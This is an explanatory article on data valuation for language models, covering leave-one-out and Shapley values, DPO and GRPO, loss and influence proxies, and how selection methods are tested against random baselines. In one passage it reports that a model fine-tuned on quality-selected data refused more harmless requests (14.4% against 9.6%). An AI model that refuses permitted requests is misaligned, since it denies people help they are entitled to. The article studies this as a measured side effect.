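# Measuring how much a training example teaches a language model

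## What does it mean for a training example to teach a model?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers usually train it in three stages. In pretraining, it learns to continue text from a very large collection. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate good answers to instructions. In preference tuning, it learns from comparisons or ratings of answers. At every stage, some examples improve the model, some leave it unchanged and some make it worse. Researchers call the study of these effects data valuation, data attribution or data selection, depending on their goal.

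An example's informativeness is how much training on it improves a given model's held-out performance on a stated measure. "Held-out" means that the model is tested on examples it did not train on. Measuring informativeness directly takes a lot of compute, so researchers mostly use proxies, which are scores that take little compute and that they hope will track it.

### Training with the example and without it

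Suppose a developer has a training set D and wants to know what one example d in it is worth. The developer trains one model on all of D and another on D with d removed, tests both on the same held-out data, and subtracts:

leave-one-out value of d = v(model trained on D) − v(model trained on D without d)

Here v is any score for which higher is better, such as accuracy. A positive difference means d helped, zero means the model would have done as well without it, and a negative difference means d did harm. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, start from this difference and note that computing it for every example takes one training run per example, plus one on the full set.

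In practice, even more compute is needed, because the order of the examples and other random choices make two runs on identical data end in slightly different models. This variation can easily exceed the effect of a single example. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on cheaper attribution methods, reports a trial with 1,024 text sequences. Measuring the effects of just 50 of them, averaged over 50 random seeds, took 2,550 training runs, because each seed required one run with all the data and 50 with one sequence missing. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, consider this kind of check computationally prohibitive for large models.

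Removing an example is only one change a developer might make. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, distinguish it from giving the example slightly more weight and from replacing the whole data mixture, and they warn that an estimate for one of these actions does not carry over to another. This matters because gradient-based methods typically estimate the effect of a small change in weight, while a developer who filters a dataset removes thousands of examples at once.

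### What the value depends on

Whether a training example is good depends partly on the model. Zhang and colleagues found that a preference pair that benefits one model may harm another. When they chose pairs separately for each model, the choices overlapped more within a model family than across families. The best data also depends on model size. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, sorted about 7,000 preference pairs from easy to difficult and trained models of three sizes on growing shares of them. The best share, read off a curve fitted to ten runs per model, was 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 81% for one with 14 billion. So some of the harder pairs were worth including only for the larger model.

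The length of training can reverse a ranking of training examples. In *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) fine-tuned student models on mathematics problems, each with several answers written by stronger models. They trained each student either on the answers it assigned the highest probability or on those it assigned the lowest. After one pass through the data, the likely answers gave better results in almost every comparison. After five passes, they were still better for the smallest students, but the unlikely answers gave higher scores on nine of ten tests for the 8-billion-parameter student and on six of ten for the 7-billion one. Some of these leads are small, including a single question on one competition test for the 8-billion student, and each score is the best of 20 checkpoints. Still, a developer who stopped after one pass would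 have drawn the wrong conclusion about the larger students.

Even within a single run, an example's effect can change sign. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a toy network to list the features of animals and plants, then retrained it with one item missing and compared the losses throughout training. While the network was learning to tell animals from plants, "dog" helped it learn "sparrow", but later, when it had to separate mammals from birds, "dog" hindered it. A leave-one-out comparison at the end of training would not show this change. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) therefore defines a narrower quantity, trajectory-specific leave-one-out, as the effect of removing an example from one particular training step.

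An example's value also depends on the rest of the training set. If any one of ten near-identical examples is enough to teach a rule, removing one changes nothing, so each has a leave-one-out value of zero, yet removing all ten loses the rule. Bai and Zhi (2026) prove this for an idealised learner in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* and conclude that an example's value is a function of what else the developer has selected. A common alternative, the Shapley value, averages the gain from adding an example over many subsets of the data, as *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) explains. In the idealised case, it gives each of the ten examples a tenth of the credit. This is fairer, but each example's score is still fixed, so a developer who picks the top scorers may select several examples that teach the same thing. In one of Bai and Zhi's experiments, with ten classes and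 room for ten examples, the top ten by Shapley value covered 6.0 classes on average, while a rule that recalculated the gain after every pick covered 9.7.

Finally, how much an example teaches depends on the test someone chooses. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares five preference datasets on 14 tasks. One of them, made of code comparisons, brought gains mainly on the code benchmarks and fell short of three general datasets on mathematics, reasoning and following instructions. The same documents can even be useful by one test and harmful by another. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment by Zachary Coalson and others on a small language model. Dropping the half of the training documents with the most estimated influence on toxic output cut toxicity by 33%, but it also raised perplexity, the usual measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, by 21%.

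Matlin and colleagues define "conditional data value" as the change in a chosen metric that results from a stated change to the data, given the current checkpoint, the data mixture and the remaining training budget. A reported value is hard to interpret if any of these is left unstated.

### How preference tuning works

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The label may come from a person or from another model. To learn from such labels, researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward r, and that the probability of an annotator preferring response A to response B is

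σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change it.

In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a number. Its loss on each pair of chosen and rejected responses is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which falls as the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's. Developers then adjust the language model so that its responses earn high rewards, minus a penalty, scaled by a constant β, for drifting away from the starting model. Without the penalty, the language model could drift toward responses on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or produce only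 a few high-scoring answers.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. Write π₀ for the reference policy, the frozen starting model ("policy" is the word in reinforcement learning for whatever chooses the actions, here the language model). The penalised problem has an exact solution: the best policy π* multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response y to a prompt x by e^(r/β) and rescales. Solving for the reward gives

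r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The rescaling term Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute in practice. Fortunately it depends only on the prompt, and Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. Putting the model in training, π, in place of π* leaves the implicit margin:

m = β log [π(chosen | x) / π₀(chosen | x)] − β log [π(rejected | x) / π₀(rejected | x)]

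The direct preference optimization (DPO) loss on the pair is −log σ(m), where m is the margin. The loss is 0.13 at a margin of 2 and 2.13 at a margin of −2.

Two properties of m affect everything built on it. First, m measures change from the reference policy, so at the first step, when π and π₀ are the same model, every pair has m = 0 and a loss of 0.69, however easy or hard the pair is. Second, m depends on how much the log-probability of the chosen response changes relative to that of the rejected one, so it can rise even when the model becomes less likely to give the chosen response. With β = 0.1, if training lowers the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 and that of the rejected one by 25, m rises to 2 and the loss falls to 0.13.

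Other developers keep the reinforcement learning. In policy-gradient training the model writes its own responses, and each update raises the probability of those that scored well and lowers that of those that scored badly. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, judges each response against others to the same prompt. The current model samples a group of responses (64 per question in that paper), a reward model or an answer checker scores them, and each response receives an advantage:

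advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose a model gives eight responses to a maths problem, with reward 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If four are right, each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If only one is right, it has an advantage of about +2.65 and the other seven have about −0.38 each. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the rewards. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) describes this problem for hard prompts, where most responses earn 0. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to prompts whose responses nearly all score alike, while not dividing gives less weight to the rare right answer to a hard question.

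In GRPO, we value prompts rather than full examples, because the model writes the responses during training. This complicates the counterfactual, since removing a prompt changes the model, which then writes different responses to all later prompts. The runs with and without the prompt therefore no longer share the rest of their data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) studies this kind of feedback, which earlier attribution work left out by treating the data source as fixed.

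### Four kinds of example

In *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) give three reasons an example might not help a model: the model has already learned it, its label is noise, or it has little to do with the test. Examples with none of these problems are worth training on. They worked mostly with image classifiers, but the same sorting applies to preference pairs. For example, a developer might use preference pairs to tune a small model that helps pupils with homework, with a validation set of school questions.

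One pair asks for the capital of France, with "Paris" chosen and "Lyon" rejected. The model already answers "Paris" practically every time, so the pair is already learned and further training on it wastes computation. (The DPO loss does not reveal this at the outset, because m starts at 0 for this pair like any other.)

In another pair, the problem is to find the original price of a shirt that costs $80 after a 20% discount. The chosen response divides 80 by 0.8 and gets $100. The rejected one adds 20% to 80 and gets $96, the mistake the model tends to make. This pair is learnable and useful because the label is right, the method is within the model's ability, and the method applies to other percentage problems in the validation set.

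In a third pair, both responses explain photosynthesis correctly and clearly, and the annotator happened to choose the slightly shorter one. Another annotator might well have picked the other, so the pair is ambiguous and the label gives little information about which response is better. Mislabelled pairs are worse. If the annotator had accidentally marked "Lyon" as chosen in the first pair, training on it would push the model towards an error.

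In the last pair, the prompt asks for a product description for an online shop whose house style puts a catalogue code at the end. The chosen response includes the code and the rejected one omits it. The label is correct and the model can learn this rule quickly, but the pair is irrelevant to the goal because no school question depends on the rule.

A pair's category depends on the model and the test. The shirt pair becomes an already learned pair once the model has learned percentages, and the catalogue pair becomes useful if the developer starts working for the shop. A bigger model may be able to learn the pairs that Gao and colleagues found too hard for a 3-billion-parameter model. A pair's loss may also not show which category it belongs to. Partway through training, the shirt pair, which the model still gets wrong, can have exactly the same high loss as the "Lyon" pair, which the annotator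 mislabelled.

### The proxies

The table lists the main proxies, what each one needs, and what it should pick out. It does not count the reference policy as a second model, since DPO requires it anyway. A held-out model is one trained on different data from the examples it scores.

| Proxy | Label | Gradient | Validation or other held-out data | Second model | Sampled responses | What it should pick out |
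|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, −log σ(m) | yes | no | no | no | no | pairs the model still orders wrongly |
| Gradient norm | yes | yes | no | no | no | pairs that would change the model's parameters most |
| Implicit margin, m | yes | no | no | no | no | how far the model has moved towards the chosen response |
| External margin | only for its sign | no | no | reward model or judge | no | how clearly one response beats the other |
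| Loss under a held-out model | yes | no | yes, to train the second model | held-out model | no | pairs too difficult for a model of this capacity |
| Reducible loss (current loss minus loss under a held-out model) | yes | no | yes, to train the second model | held-out model | no | loss that further training can remove |
| Reward variance | no | no | no | reward model or answer checker | yes | prompts to which the model's responses differ in quality |
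| Influence | yes | yes | yes | no | no | pairs that would lower validation loss if given more weight |
| Acquisition function (active learning) | no | sometimes | no | sometimes | sometimes | unlabelled pairs whose labels would teach the model most |

The loss, the gradient norm and the two margins contain no term for the developer's goal, so they cannot directly distinguish the shirt pair from the catalogue pair.

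## How can a measure of informativeness be tested?

The most direct way to test a proxy is to score some examples, retrain the model without each one in turn, and check whether performance drops most when the high-scoring examples are removed. This test is rarely conclusive for language models, because removing one example usually changes the result less than changing the random seed does. Researchers therefore use tests that change much more of the data at once, which provide better evidence about sets of examples than about single ones.

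### One pair against the noise

Suppose a developer has 40,000 preference pairs and wants to know how much one pair affects accuracy on held-out pairs. Accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 points when the model is trained on different random halves of the data, and 0.3 points when a run is repeated on the same data with a new seed.

If the effects of the pairs add up, and a typical pair moves accuracy up or down by e, then each pair contributes e²/4 to the variance, because it has an even chance of being in a given half. All 40,000 pairs contribute 10,000e², which is a standard deviation of 100e. Setting 100e equal to 0.5 gives e = 0.005 points, one sixtieth of the seed noise of 0.3 points. The difference between the average of R runs with a given pair and R runs without it has a standard error of 0.3 × √(2/R). To test a single pair, the developer would need 7,200 runs of each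 kind just to make the standard error as small as the effect.

The noise in this example is realistic. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) retrained three small models on hundreds of random halves of their data, with 20 or 40 seeds per half, and recorded the outputs on single test examples. The seed caused 0.19 times as much variance as the choice of half in one language model and 0.39 times as much in another (the ratio is 0.36 in the example above). In an image classifier, the seed caused 3.43 times as much variance, so even training on a different half of the data typically changed the output less than changing the seed. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) also found that noise often dominates the estimated effects of single examples.

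Researchers can reduce the noise by pairing the runs. In the leave-one-out trial with 1,024 text sequences, *LoRIF* gave both runs in each pair the same initial weights and data order, and removed the left-out sequence from its batch without shifting the later ones. After averaging over 50 seeds, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.36 for one influence method and 0.40 for another. Any noise left after averaging also lowers the correlation, so it is hard to say how much of the shortfall from 1 is due to the methods themselves.

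### Retraining on random subsets

Removing half the data has a far larger effect than removing one example, so it takes far fewer runs to measure. In 2022 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues used this to build datamodels. They retrained a model on many random subsets and fitted a simple formula that predicts its output on a test example from the list of training examples in the subset. The linear datamodeling score, which Sung Min Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same kind of retraining to grade other methods. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) describes the procedure:

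1. Draw random subsets of the training data, each containing a fixed share of it, such as half.
2. Train the model on each subset several times with different seeds, and average its output on a chosen test example.
3. Predict the result for each subset by adding up the scores of the examples in it.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results, and average it over many test examples.

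If the effects of training examples add up, the correlation across random subsets, before the conversion to ranks, equals the correlation between individual examples' scores and their true effects. A researcher can therefore learn how well a proxy ranks examples overall without measuring the effect of any single example.

The procedure still takes a lot of compute. Using 100 subsets with five seeds each requires 500 training runs, which limits it to small models. Seed noise also lowers the measured correlation. Vary and colleagues show that it turns a true correlation ρ into ρ/√(1 + λ/R), where λ is the ratio of seed variance to subset variance and R is the number of seeds per subset. For their image classifier, a perfect method would score only 0.77 with five seeds and 0.48 with one. By estimating the seed variance and correcting for it, they obtained the usual five-seed score just as accurately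 with two to five times fewer runs. Even with less noise, the scores are moderate. An influence method scored 0.46 on GPT-2, a small language model.

The test's bigger weakness is that it handles redundant examples poorly. If the data contains ten near-identical examples, a random half leaves out all ten only once in 1,024 draws, so the test almost never shows how a model performs when it hasn't been taught the rule they contain. It therefore barely penalises a proxy for giving all ten a high score.

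Adding the scores of individual examples can fail to predict the value of a set, even with only four examples. Suppose A and A′ teach one rule, B and B′ teach another, and the test requires both rules. By symmetry, all four examples get the same score, so adding scores predicts the same value for all six possible pairs. But a model trained on {A, A′} or {B, B′} fails the test, while a model trained on any of the other four pairs passes. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives a case with the same counts and points out that the linear datamodeling score assesses only predictions made by adding scores.

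For models too large to retrain, *LoRIF* uses a quicker check, the tail-patch score. This is the increase in the probability of the test answer after one gradient step on the top-ranked examples. On GPT-2, the score agreed well with the linear datamodeling score for gradient-based methods. However, the effect of one step at the end of training is a poor predictor of the effect of a whole training run on those examples.

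### Training on the selected and the dropped data

A developer can test a data filter more directly by training one model on the data it selects and another on the same amount of data it drops. If the first model performs no better than the second, the proxy has failed at that cut-off. This test compares the two ends of the ranking, so it produces a larger difference than most other tests and needs fewer random seeds.

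Comparing the selected half with the dropped half can also make a proxy look better than it is. Suppose a score detects mislabelled pairs and is otherwise random. The dropped half then contains all the bad labels, so training on the selected half gives much better results, even though the order within that half means nothing. A finer split helps. Zhang and colleagues divided 5,000 preference pairs into thirds by influence and continued DPO on each third separately. Loss on held-out pairs rose with the lowest third, fell steadily with the middle third, and fell and then rose with the highest. Comparing only the top and bottom halves could have hidden the problem with the highest third.

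Researchers can also remove the top or bottom of the ranking and train on the rest. *LoRIF* ranked 232,585 blocks of text by their estimated influence on each of ten test passages. Removing the top quarter raised perplexity on the passage by 13.1 on average, while removing the bottom quarter lowered it by 4.2. This is good evidence that the ranking separates helpful groups of blocks from harmful ones, though it does not show that any particular block was helpful.

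### Random selection with the same budget

In practice, the most important comparison is with a random sample of the same size, which many methods do not beat. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, tested five difficulty scores for supervised fine-tuning on three question-answering datasets, keeping between 1% and 75% of the data. Random selection was competitive throughout and often the best. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) likewise found that random subsets often match or beat popular selection methods, especially as more data is selected.

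Pandia and colleagues think the cause is redundancy among high-scoring examples. They grouped the training data into clusters and measured how far each selected subset's mix of clusters differed from that of the full data. Random subsets always matched the full data most closely, and accuracy tended to fall as the difference grew, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. Subset size may explain some of this, since larger subsets tend to match the mix better and also train better models. Taking one example from each cluster, regardless of difficulty, beat selecting by difficulty score and roughly matched random selection. It also beat random selection on a more varied mixture of datasets, where a small random sample can miss whole topics. So a score that loses to random selection may still be right about single examples, which might each be useful alone but redundant together.

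Beating the full dataset is much weaker evidence, because a random sample can sometimes do it too. In *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026), 10,000 random examples gave better average results than the whole pool on one of two models, for all three pools tested. The same thing can happen in preference tuning. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 43,835 pairs about helpfulness and then on a random 5% of them. The random sample improved preference accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with 3.8 for the full set, and reduced general ability by 2.1 points instead of 5.4. Any selection method that keeps 5% of this data should have to beat the random sample's results.

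Both sides of the comparison also need several seeds. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), the error measure fell from 0.049 to 0.035 as the training set grew from 2,000 to 3,000 items, which looked like a benefit of more data. With three new seeds, the average stayed at about 0.040 regardless of the training set's size. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between training runs was about twice the error bar that papers usually report, which covers only variation from the choice of test questions.

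### What else can produce a difference

Even a clear win over random selection can have causes other than informativeness, such as response length. If a filter tends to select pairs with long chosen responses, the tuned model may write longer answers, which the language models that judge many benchmarks tend to favour. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 prompts, reports a length-controlled win rate for this reason. Longer examples also contain more training tokens, so two subsets with the same number of examples may differ in their total number of tokens.

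The number of training steps often differs as well. Kim and colleagues trained for three epochs with 128 pairs per batch, which comes to about 1,030 steps on the full helpfulness data and 51 on a 5% subset. A model trained for twenty times as many steps can drift further from its starting point, so some of the damage from the full dataset may come from the length of training. Stopping a full-data run after 51 steps would help separate the effect of the data from the effect of training length.

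The result of a test also depends on the fraction of the data kept. In Pandia and colleagues' experiments, the performance of most methods levelled off by the time they kept half the data. On such datasets, matching full performance with 50% of the data is therefore very little evidence that a filter picks informative examples. A fair test reports results for several fractions, including small ones.

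Researchers often choose the fraction, or the cut-off score, by trying several values. If they do this on the test benchmark, they will find a gain where none exists. For example, if ten cut-offs are equally good and seed noise is 0.5 points, the best-scoring one will on average look about 0.8 points better than it is. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the value on separate validation data, or by giving the random baseline the same number of attempts.

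Using one reward model both to select the pairs and to judge the result is a more serious problem. If that model overrates confident answers, it will select pairs that teach confidence and then reward the tuned model for it. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) saw win rates rise under the judge that had labelled the training pairs while general ability fell. Using a different judge helps, but judges are also noisy. *SGDPO* (2025) found that AlpacaEval 2.0 results varied notably when GPT judged identical answers again. With only 805 prompts, a win rate near 50% also has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a two-point gain on one run is weak evidence.

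### Saving computation and saving labels

A selection method may be meant to save computation, to save labels, or to produce a better model however much computation and labelling that takes. Loss, gradient norm and influence all require the label, so a developer can compute them only after annotators have done their work. Only a method that chooses pairs before labelling, as active learning does, can save labels. A test of such a method should compare it with random selection at the same number of labels, even if the training runs use the same amount of computation.

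If the aim is to save compute, the compute used for scoring counts too. Training on an example takes roughly three times the compute of a forward pass, in which the model only calculates its output. If a forward pass takes one unit, one epoch on 40,000 examples takes 120,000 units, and one epoch on half of them takes 60,000. Scoring all 40,000 by loss adds 40,000 units, for a total of 100,000, which is a modest saving. Scoring them by gradient adds about 120,000, for a total of 180,000, which is 50% more than training on everything. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) uses a more general model and comes to the similar conclusion that gradient-based selection cannot be the best use of compute when scoring takes more compute than an epoch of training. It can be worthwhile when a small model scores the examples for a much larger one.

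The computation required is substantial even for small models. Zhang and colleagues needed about ten hours on one H100 graphics processor to compute influence for 5,000 pairs with a 1-billion-parameter model. The forward passes for their faster substitute took five minutes, not counting the time to train the second model it requires. Reusing the scores in many runs reduces the computation per run, but Zhang and colleagues also found that the right choice of pairs depends on the model, which limits reuse.

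### What counts as a gain

Two papers from 2026 look at side effects of data selection that a single benchmark would miss.

Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, studied online selection, in which examples are scored as training proceeds and the best are kept. They applied it during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference tuning, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10% of the tokens in a pool of about 300,000 examples, with three seeds. Selecting by loss and selecting by a quality score gave similar task results (70.8 and 71.6, against 67.9 for random selection), but the models' behaviour differed much more. The loss-selected model refused 76.9% of harmful requests, the quality-selected model 85.1%, and the model trained on randomly selected examples 81.2%. The quality-selected model also refused more harmless requests (14.4% against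 9.6%) and wrote longer answers.

Besides these measurements, Zeng and colleagues offer a theory that covers a single gradient step. To a first approximation, the difference in behaviour between two selection methods depends on the difference between their average gradients. Validation loss does not determine that difference, so two methods can have the same validation loss and still produce different behaviour. If examples with the same attribute, such as a refusal, have similar gradients, then the degree to which each attribute is over-represented in the selected data sets an upper limit on how much behaviour can change. It does not predict the direction of the change.

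They nevertheless say that the selected data predicts the direction of the shift, and their results support this only in part. Quality selection over-represented refusals by a factor of 1.47, and the model refused more. Loss selection also over-represented them, by a factor of 1.25, but the model refused fewer harmful requests than under random selection. It is also unclear how large the shifts are relative to noise, because only the task scores have error bars. The overall drift score is supposed to be in units of seed-to-seed variation, yet its values for the selection methods at this budget run from 0.13 to 0.42. Taken literally, these values would make every shift smaller than the noise, so the score may be on another scale.

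Kim and colleagues deal with preference tuning directly. Their method, BALIGN, tries to remove pairs that erode general abilities, which they measure as the average over five benchmarks of knowledge, instruction following, reasoning, code and mathematics. It gives each pair three risk scores:

- the gap between the average log-probabilities per token that the reference policy gives the chosen and rejected responses, whichever is higher
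- the difference in length between the two responses
- the overlap in vocabulary between the pair and a sample of general-ability data

They sorted pairs into five equal groups by each score and trained a model on each group. When they sorted by log-probability gap, the loss of general ability was 0.08 points for the lowest-risk group, 0.84 for the fourth and 3.48 for the fifth, so most of the loss came from the most extreme pairs. When they sorted by length difference, the loss rose unevenly from 0.38 to 2.19 points. The loss had no clear relation to vocabulary overlap, but the gain in preference accuracy fell from 3.80 points in the lowest-overlap group to 1.67 in the highest.

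BALIGN adds the three scores and keeps the 5% of pairs with the lowest total. The table gives the results for the Llama model, in percentage points. Selective DPO, Gao and colleagues' method, drops pairs that are too difficult for the model.

| Training data | Helpfulness: general ability lost | Helpfulness: preference accuracy gained | Harmlessness: general ability lost | Harmlessness: preference accuracy gained |
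|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 5.35 | 3.76 | 5.42 | 8.67 |
| Random 5% | 2.09 | 3.16 | 1.08 | 7.00 |
| Selective DPO, 5% | 5.18 | 5.64 | 5.41 | 10.53 |
| BALIGN, 5% | 0.86 | 4.61 | 0.93 | 10.82 |

Judged by preference accuracy alone, Selective DPO is the best choice for helpfulness, but it reduced the model's general ability almost as much as training on everything did. BALIGN's advantage over random selection is less certain, partly because Kim and colleagues report no repeat runs with different seeds. On helpfulness, BALIGN preserved 1.23 points more general ability than the random sample, but about nine tenths of that comes from one coding benchmark, HumanEval, where the difference is nine problems out of 164. On harmlessness, the two are nearly equal in general ability, and BALIGN's lead is in preference accuracy, which is how often the model gives the chosen response a higher total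 log-probability than the rejected one. This measure does not test whether the model writes better answers, and it is sensitive to length because each extra token lowers a response's total.

Kim and colleagues explain the vocabulary score by arguing that pairs with unfamiliar vocabulary update different parameters from those that support general abilities, so the two kinds of learning do not interfere. This explanation is untested because they did not measure how much the gradients overlap. If this overlap were the main cause of forgetting, the groups with more shared vocabulary should have lost more general ability, but those groups did not lose more in Kim and colleagues' own experiment.

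## Does a high loss mark an example worth training on?

Loss takes almost no extra work to compute because training already produces it. The argument for selecting examples by loss is that a model has little to learn from an example it already predicts well. In DPO, this follows from the gradient of the loss on a pair, which contains the factor σ(−m), where m is the implicit margin. The factor is 0.02 at a margin of 4 and 0.73 at a margin of −1. Other things being equal, a pair that the model orders wrongly by a margin of −1 therefore changes the parameters about forty times as much as a pair it orders correctly by a margin of 4. Skipping pairs with large positive margins should lose very little.

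A pair can also have a high loss because its label is wrong or arbitrary, or because the model can't learn it. When the label is wrong, the loss is higher the more strongly the model prefers the right answer. If the model prefers "Paris" to "Lyon" by a margin of 4 and the annotator marked "Lyon" as chosen, then m is −4, the loss is 4.02 and the factor is 0.98, so the mistake gets nearly the largest possible weight. If the label is arbitrary because annotators would split evenly on that kind of pair, no model can get its average loss on new pairs of that kind below 0.69. If 80% of annotators would agree, the minimum is 0.50. A small model may never learn to tell a correct proof from a subtly flawed one, however many such pairs it trains on.

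### Perplexity

For plain text, the loss is the average negative log-probability of each token, and perplexity is the exponential of that average. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. High perplexity shows that a model predicts a text poorly, but not that training on the text will help. *PPL-Factory* (2026) gives the usual argument for high-perplexity text, which is that a model can learn from text it predicts poorly. Random digits are an exception, because a list of them has a perplexity of about 10 per digit and no amount of training on such lists will help a model predict the next digit.

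*Compute-Constrained Data Selection* describes two older selection rules, one that keeps the text with the highest perplexity and one that keeps text from the middle of the range. In pretraining, selecting either extreme seems to work worse than sampling uniformly. *DataMan* (2025) reports a test perplexity (lower is better) of 10.75 for a model trained on a uniform sample, 11.34 for one trained on the highest-perplexity text and 16.04 for one trained on the lowest-perplexity text, which is the most predictable.

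The results for supervised fine-tuning are not much better. Pandia and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on parts of a varied mixture of 50,000 examples. Trained on the 1% with the highest perplexity, the model scored 11.5% on hard reasoning problems and 6.5% on a coding test, compared with 47.4% and 30.8% when trained on a random 1%. With 5% to 25% of the data, high-perplexity and random examples gave similar results on reasoning and general knowledge, but random examples were better on coding at three of the four sizes.

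Redundancy among the selected examples cannot be the whole explanation. Pandia and colleagues took the highest-perplexity example from each cluster of their question-answering data, which guarantees variety. They saw no noticeable gain over taking a random example from each cluster, and the results were worse when they selected little data.

Easier text may suit small training sets. *Data Whisperer* (2025) selected 1% of each of three datasets, and in each case the selected examples had a lower perplexity than the full data. This is only indirect evidence, because the examples were not selected for their perplexity. Even where selecting by perplexity helps, scoring the examples takes compute. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* estimates that the benefit outweighs that compute only when the model being trained is at least five times as large as the model that does the scoring.

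### Loss under the current model and under a held-out model

The meaning of a high loss depends on which model computes it. Under the current model, it means that the model has not learned the example, which it may do in the next hundred steps or never. A low loss is ambiguous too, because after several passes through the data a model can memorise a wrong label and predict it confidently.

A held-out model cannot have memorised the pair's label, so a high loss means that what it learned from other, similar pairs failed to predict that label. The label may be wrong or arbitrary, or the pair may be too hard for a model of this capacity, all of which are reasons to drop it. But the pair may also be the only one in the dataset that teaches some rule, which is a reason to keep it.

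Suppose the shirt pair and the mislabelled "Lyon" pair from the homework example both have a current loss of 1.5. A held-out model that has seen other percentage problems might have a loss of 0.3 on the shirt pair and 3 on the "Lyon" pair. Reducible loss, which a later section covers, is the current loss minus the held-out model's loss.

A developer who wants the model to learn from its mistakes would keep pairs with a high current loss, and one who worries about bad or unlearnable pairs would drop those with a high held-out loss. The two policies are compatible.

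### How Selective DPO ranks pairs

Gao and colleagues' method, Selective DPO, uses held-out loss. They started from a more direct measure of difficulty, adapted from *When Do Curricula Work?* (2020). That paper recorded the epoch from which an image classifier always classified a given image correctly, and found that networks of the same family learned images in broadly the same order.

For preference pairs, Gao and colleagues define the learned step as the earliest training step after which m stays above 0.4. At that margin, the model gives the label a 60% probability. They compute the learned step only on pairs outside the training data, so that it doesn't depend on when the model trained on the pair. They followed 300 such pairs through 40 runs, training each of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on ten random subsets of the training data. Learned steps ranged from 1 to 948, and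 the models learned the pairs in a similar order across runs.

Finding the learned step requires testing the model after every update, which is impractical for a whole dataset. Gao and colleagues therefore replace it with a score that they call validation loss:

1. Split the training pairs at random into two halves.
2. Train one model on each half with DPO.
3. Compute each pair's DPO loss under the model that did not train on it.
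4. Do this three times with new splits, and average the three losses for each pair.

This takes six held-out models. "Held-out loss" is a clearer name for the score of a single pair than "validation loss", which usually means a model's average loss on a validation set.

The rank correlation between average learned step and average held-out loss was between 0.92 and 0.93 for each of the four models, which justifies using one in place of the other. It is weaker evidence that either measures difficulty, because both are computed from m. The learned step is the step at which m rises above 0.4, and the held-out loss is a function of m at the end of training. A mislabelled pair would also tend to have a late learned step and a high held-out loss.

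The procedure also takes about as much compute as four ordinary runs. The six runs on half the data account for three of these, and scoring every pair three times accounts for roughly one more. The extra compute is therefore worthwhile only if Selective DPO produces a better model or developers reuse the ranking many times.

### What dropping the hardest pairs achieved

Gao and colleagues tested the ranking on four models (Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B) and two datasets, UltraFeedback, which has about 61,000 pairs, and Argilla-7k, which is smaller and has a reputation for clean labels. They trained each model in three ways: on all the pairs in random order, on the pairs sorted from easy to hard, and on only the easiest pairs (50% of UltraFeedback or 60% of Argilla-7k) in random order. They repeated each run with three seeds and used a reward model, ArmoRM, to compare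 the trained models' answers to the AlpacaEval 2 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's.

In all eight combinations, the models did better when trained on the easier pairs. Sorting these pairs instead of shuffling them made little difference, so the benefit came mainly from leaving out the hard pairs. On UltraFeedback, training on the hard pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4 points on average.

The final version of Selective DPO trains on the easiest half of UltraFeedback, in order from easy to hard. On AlpacaEval 2, it raised the raw win rate from 12.5% to 28.9% for Mistral and from 15.5% to 25.3% for Llama. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that part of these gains comes from longer answers. When the benchmark corrects for length, the gains are 12.0 points for Mistral and 6.7 for Llama.

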